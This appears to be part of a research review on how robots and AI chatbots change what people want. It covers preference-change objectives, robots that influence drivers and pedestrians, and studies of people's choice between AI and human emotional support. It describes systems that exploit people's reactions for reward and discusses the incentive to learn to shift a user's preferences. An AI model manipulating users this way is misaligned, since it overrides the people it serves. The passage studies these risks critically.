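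The scores also can't distinguish good influence from bad. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it when she is energised. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, though many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A critic could reply that the description leaves out relevant facts, such as Diana having hired a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but doubt that a designer could ever list everything relevant.

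They suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, so that Diana could say in advance whether she wants the trainer to push her. That would help in many cases, but they also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Although her earlier instruction is clear, the assistant still has to decide whether to follow it or her new request.

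They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. They also assume that the system has complete information about the person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. This strengthens the conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with that information.

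Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes should count. Societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want. These analogies are not evidence about machines, but they suggest the more modest goal of building a robot whose trade-offs people find acceptable, even if it doesn't follow a perfect rule.

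### The case that robots are especially persuasive

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that robots change what people want more easily than other technology does. People react to a robot in the room partly as they would to another person, so it affects their behaviour more than a screen does. Behaviour can create preferences as well as express them, so a robot that adapts to its user will change the user's preferences. A robot with an objective of its own could make people more predictable so that they are easier to serve.

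Their evidence is mostly about the first step. They cite studies in which people were more likely to follow health instructions from a robot than from a tablet, spent longer with a robot than with a computer, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. These studies measured compliance, engagement and conformity, and they don't show that people wanted anything different afterwards. Someone can follow a robot's instructions out of politeness, as may have happened in the study where people walked around at a small robot's request but did so less a week later. Franklin and Ashton conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot forms new preferences, which goes well beyond this evidence.

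Psychological research gives the second step some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If this also applies to people using robots, a new user with no settled view of the detour is easier to influence than one who has asked for it every day for a year.

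People sometimes conform only weakly to robots. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), people matched images with keywords alongside two robots, one of which showed an awareness of human values. Participants did not follow that robot's answers more than the other's, although they looked at it slightly more. When both robots disagreed with them, participants had only a weak tendency to conform.

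### Influence that wears off

Other researchers want robots to have more influence over people, because influence can make robots better partners. A self-driving car that edges into a lane so that another driver makes room may merge more smoothly than one that waits for a gap. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot influential if its actions change a person's behaviour in a way that increases the robot's reward, even if the person's preferences stay the same.

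They first tested a standard method for planning such actions, in which the robot assumes that people always respond to the same move in the same way. Forty-five people online and ten people using a steering wheel and pedals met a simulated autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Participants earned points for making progress, while the car was rewarded for slowing them down. The car succeeded at first, but by the last encounters the online participants were passing it instead of yielding significantly more often (p < 0.001), and the steering-wheel group was getting significantly farther (p < 0.001). The steering-wheel group had practised beforehand until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so they had probably learned about the car rather than about driving. The online participants showed no significant change at the roundabout, but they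 had rarely yielded there to begin with.

The framework that Sagheb and colleagues propose models this adaptation at two speeds:

- The person acts according to their current strategy, such as driving defensively.
- Their strategy changes in response to the robot, following a set of rules, such as "slow down if it cuts in".
- The rules themselves change with experience. After several cut-ins, the rule may become "speed up before it can cut in".

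Earlier methods left out the robot's effect on the person's preference. The robot can't observe the person's strategy or the rules by which the preference changes, so it assigns probabilities to them, updates those probabilities from what the person does, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. Exact solutions are often too slow to compute, so designers have to simplify the problem.

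In one study, 11 people crossed the path of a flying drone 25 times with each of two versions. One version always gave way at the same distance. The other used a simplified form of the framework that rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its aims, so it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. This second version spent significantly less time backing up (p < 0.001), but the test treated several hundred crossings by the same 11 people as independent. In another study, 20 people drove alongside a simulated car that used the full framework, the standard planner, or the standard planner with random variation in its movements. Over 30 encounters each on a highway and at an intersection, the car slowed drivers down more with the full framework than with either alternative (p < 0.001).

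People also found that car harder to predict than the other two. Its influence seems to have lasted partly because drivers couldn't work out what it would do, though random variation alone did not make the influence last. Unpredictability is a drawback in a household robot, since people can't easily stay out of the way of an arm they can't predict. It is also debatable whether the influence was useful. It might be if the drivers were speeding, but in the experiment they were only trying to earn points offered by the researchers.

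Nothing suggests that the drivers' preferences changed. They had the same reason to make progress in the last encounter as in the first, and yielded only when the car gave them little choice. A robot that inferred their preferences from their driving, without accounting for its own influence, would conclude that they had come to prefer driving more cautiously.

### Talking to an AI instead of a person

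Experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues, published in August 2026 as *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, give more direct evidence that a machine can shift what people say they want. The researchers asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned people to text with one or the other for five minutes, and told them which it was. Afterwards, people chose between an AI and a human stranger for the next time they had such an experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

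Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But the number of people who had chosen each partner beforehand suggests that most of the gap came from the other group:

| Partner in the chat | People | Chose an AI before | Chose an AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the overall share of people who chose an AI, while talking to a stranger reduced it by almost 17 points. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Still, the experiment gives stronger evidence that talking to a person draws people toward human company than that talking to an AI draws them away from it.

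People also learned from the conversations. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After talking to a stranger, they rated strangers as 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected. What they learned could change which listener someone chose, even if that person had wanted a kind, uncritical one all along.

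The month-long study gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. (They also varied whether people typed or spoke, for a separate study.) On the first and last days, 981 people reported whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They could name both an AI and a person, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

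| Conversations | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Person, day 1 | Person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Familiarity with ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the non-personal group also used it every day and hardly changed. After adjusting for people's initial preference for AI, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.3 times as high in the open-ended group. The personal group also moved away from human partners significantly more than the non-personal group did (p = 0.010), but the open-ended group did not (p = 0.15). Even in the personal group, nearly three-quarters of people named a human partner at the end.

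However, the groups already differed on the first day. The share who would choose an AI was 11 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap in a study of this size. Dropouts may explain the gap. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding many who missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to leave the personal group, those who stayed may have been easier to persuade. The adjustment for initial preference only partly corrects for this.

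Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if, during their conversations, it had often validated their feelings, expressed affection or shown empathy, and if they had often shared problems or asked for support. These are correlations, so they don't show that the AI's warmth caused the shift. People who were already growing fond of the AI may have opened up more, and so received more sympathy.

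The study relied on what people said they would choose and did not record whether they confided less in friends. It also measured preferences only on the first and last days. The shift may have appeared in the first week and been fading by the fourth, as the simple autonomous car's influence did, or it may still have been growing.

### What carries over to robots

The argument about incentives applies to robots as much as to chatbots, but not to all robots equally. If a robot arm learns a user's weights and then plans each trip separately, it cannot discover that one alarming trip makes it easier to score well on later ones. A robot that learns by trial and error to maximise approval over months could discover this, as could one that learns from ratings in a simulator, if the simulated users change their minds as real ones do. TAMER, which treats a trainer's ratings as fixed rewards, falls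 under the real-time objective in Carroll and colleagues' classification.

The evidence from conversations applies best to companion robots, such as ElliQ, which also talk to people every day and may compete with human company. We can learn little from it about how someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup. Shi and colleagues' experiments used no physical robot. Franklin and Ashton's argument implies that a robot in the room would have a larger effect than text on a screen, and repeating the month-long study with both a robot and text would test that.

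None of these studies shows a robot that learned to change people's preferences because doing so earned it more reward. In the driving and drone experiments, the robots exploited people's reactions for reward, but they changed only people's behaviour.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences. Such a limit would restrain Bob's system without anyone having to decide which version of Bob is right, but it would restrain Diana's trainer just as much. The robot would also have to know how the person's preferences would have developed without it, which it can't observe in a single home. A manufacturer could estimate this across many homes by randomly giving some a robot that adapts to its user and others one whose behaviour stays fixed, then asking users in both groups the same comparison queries every month.
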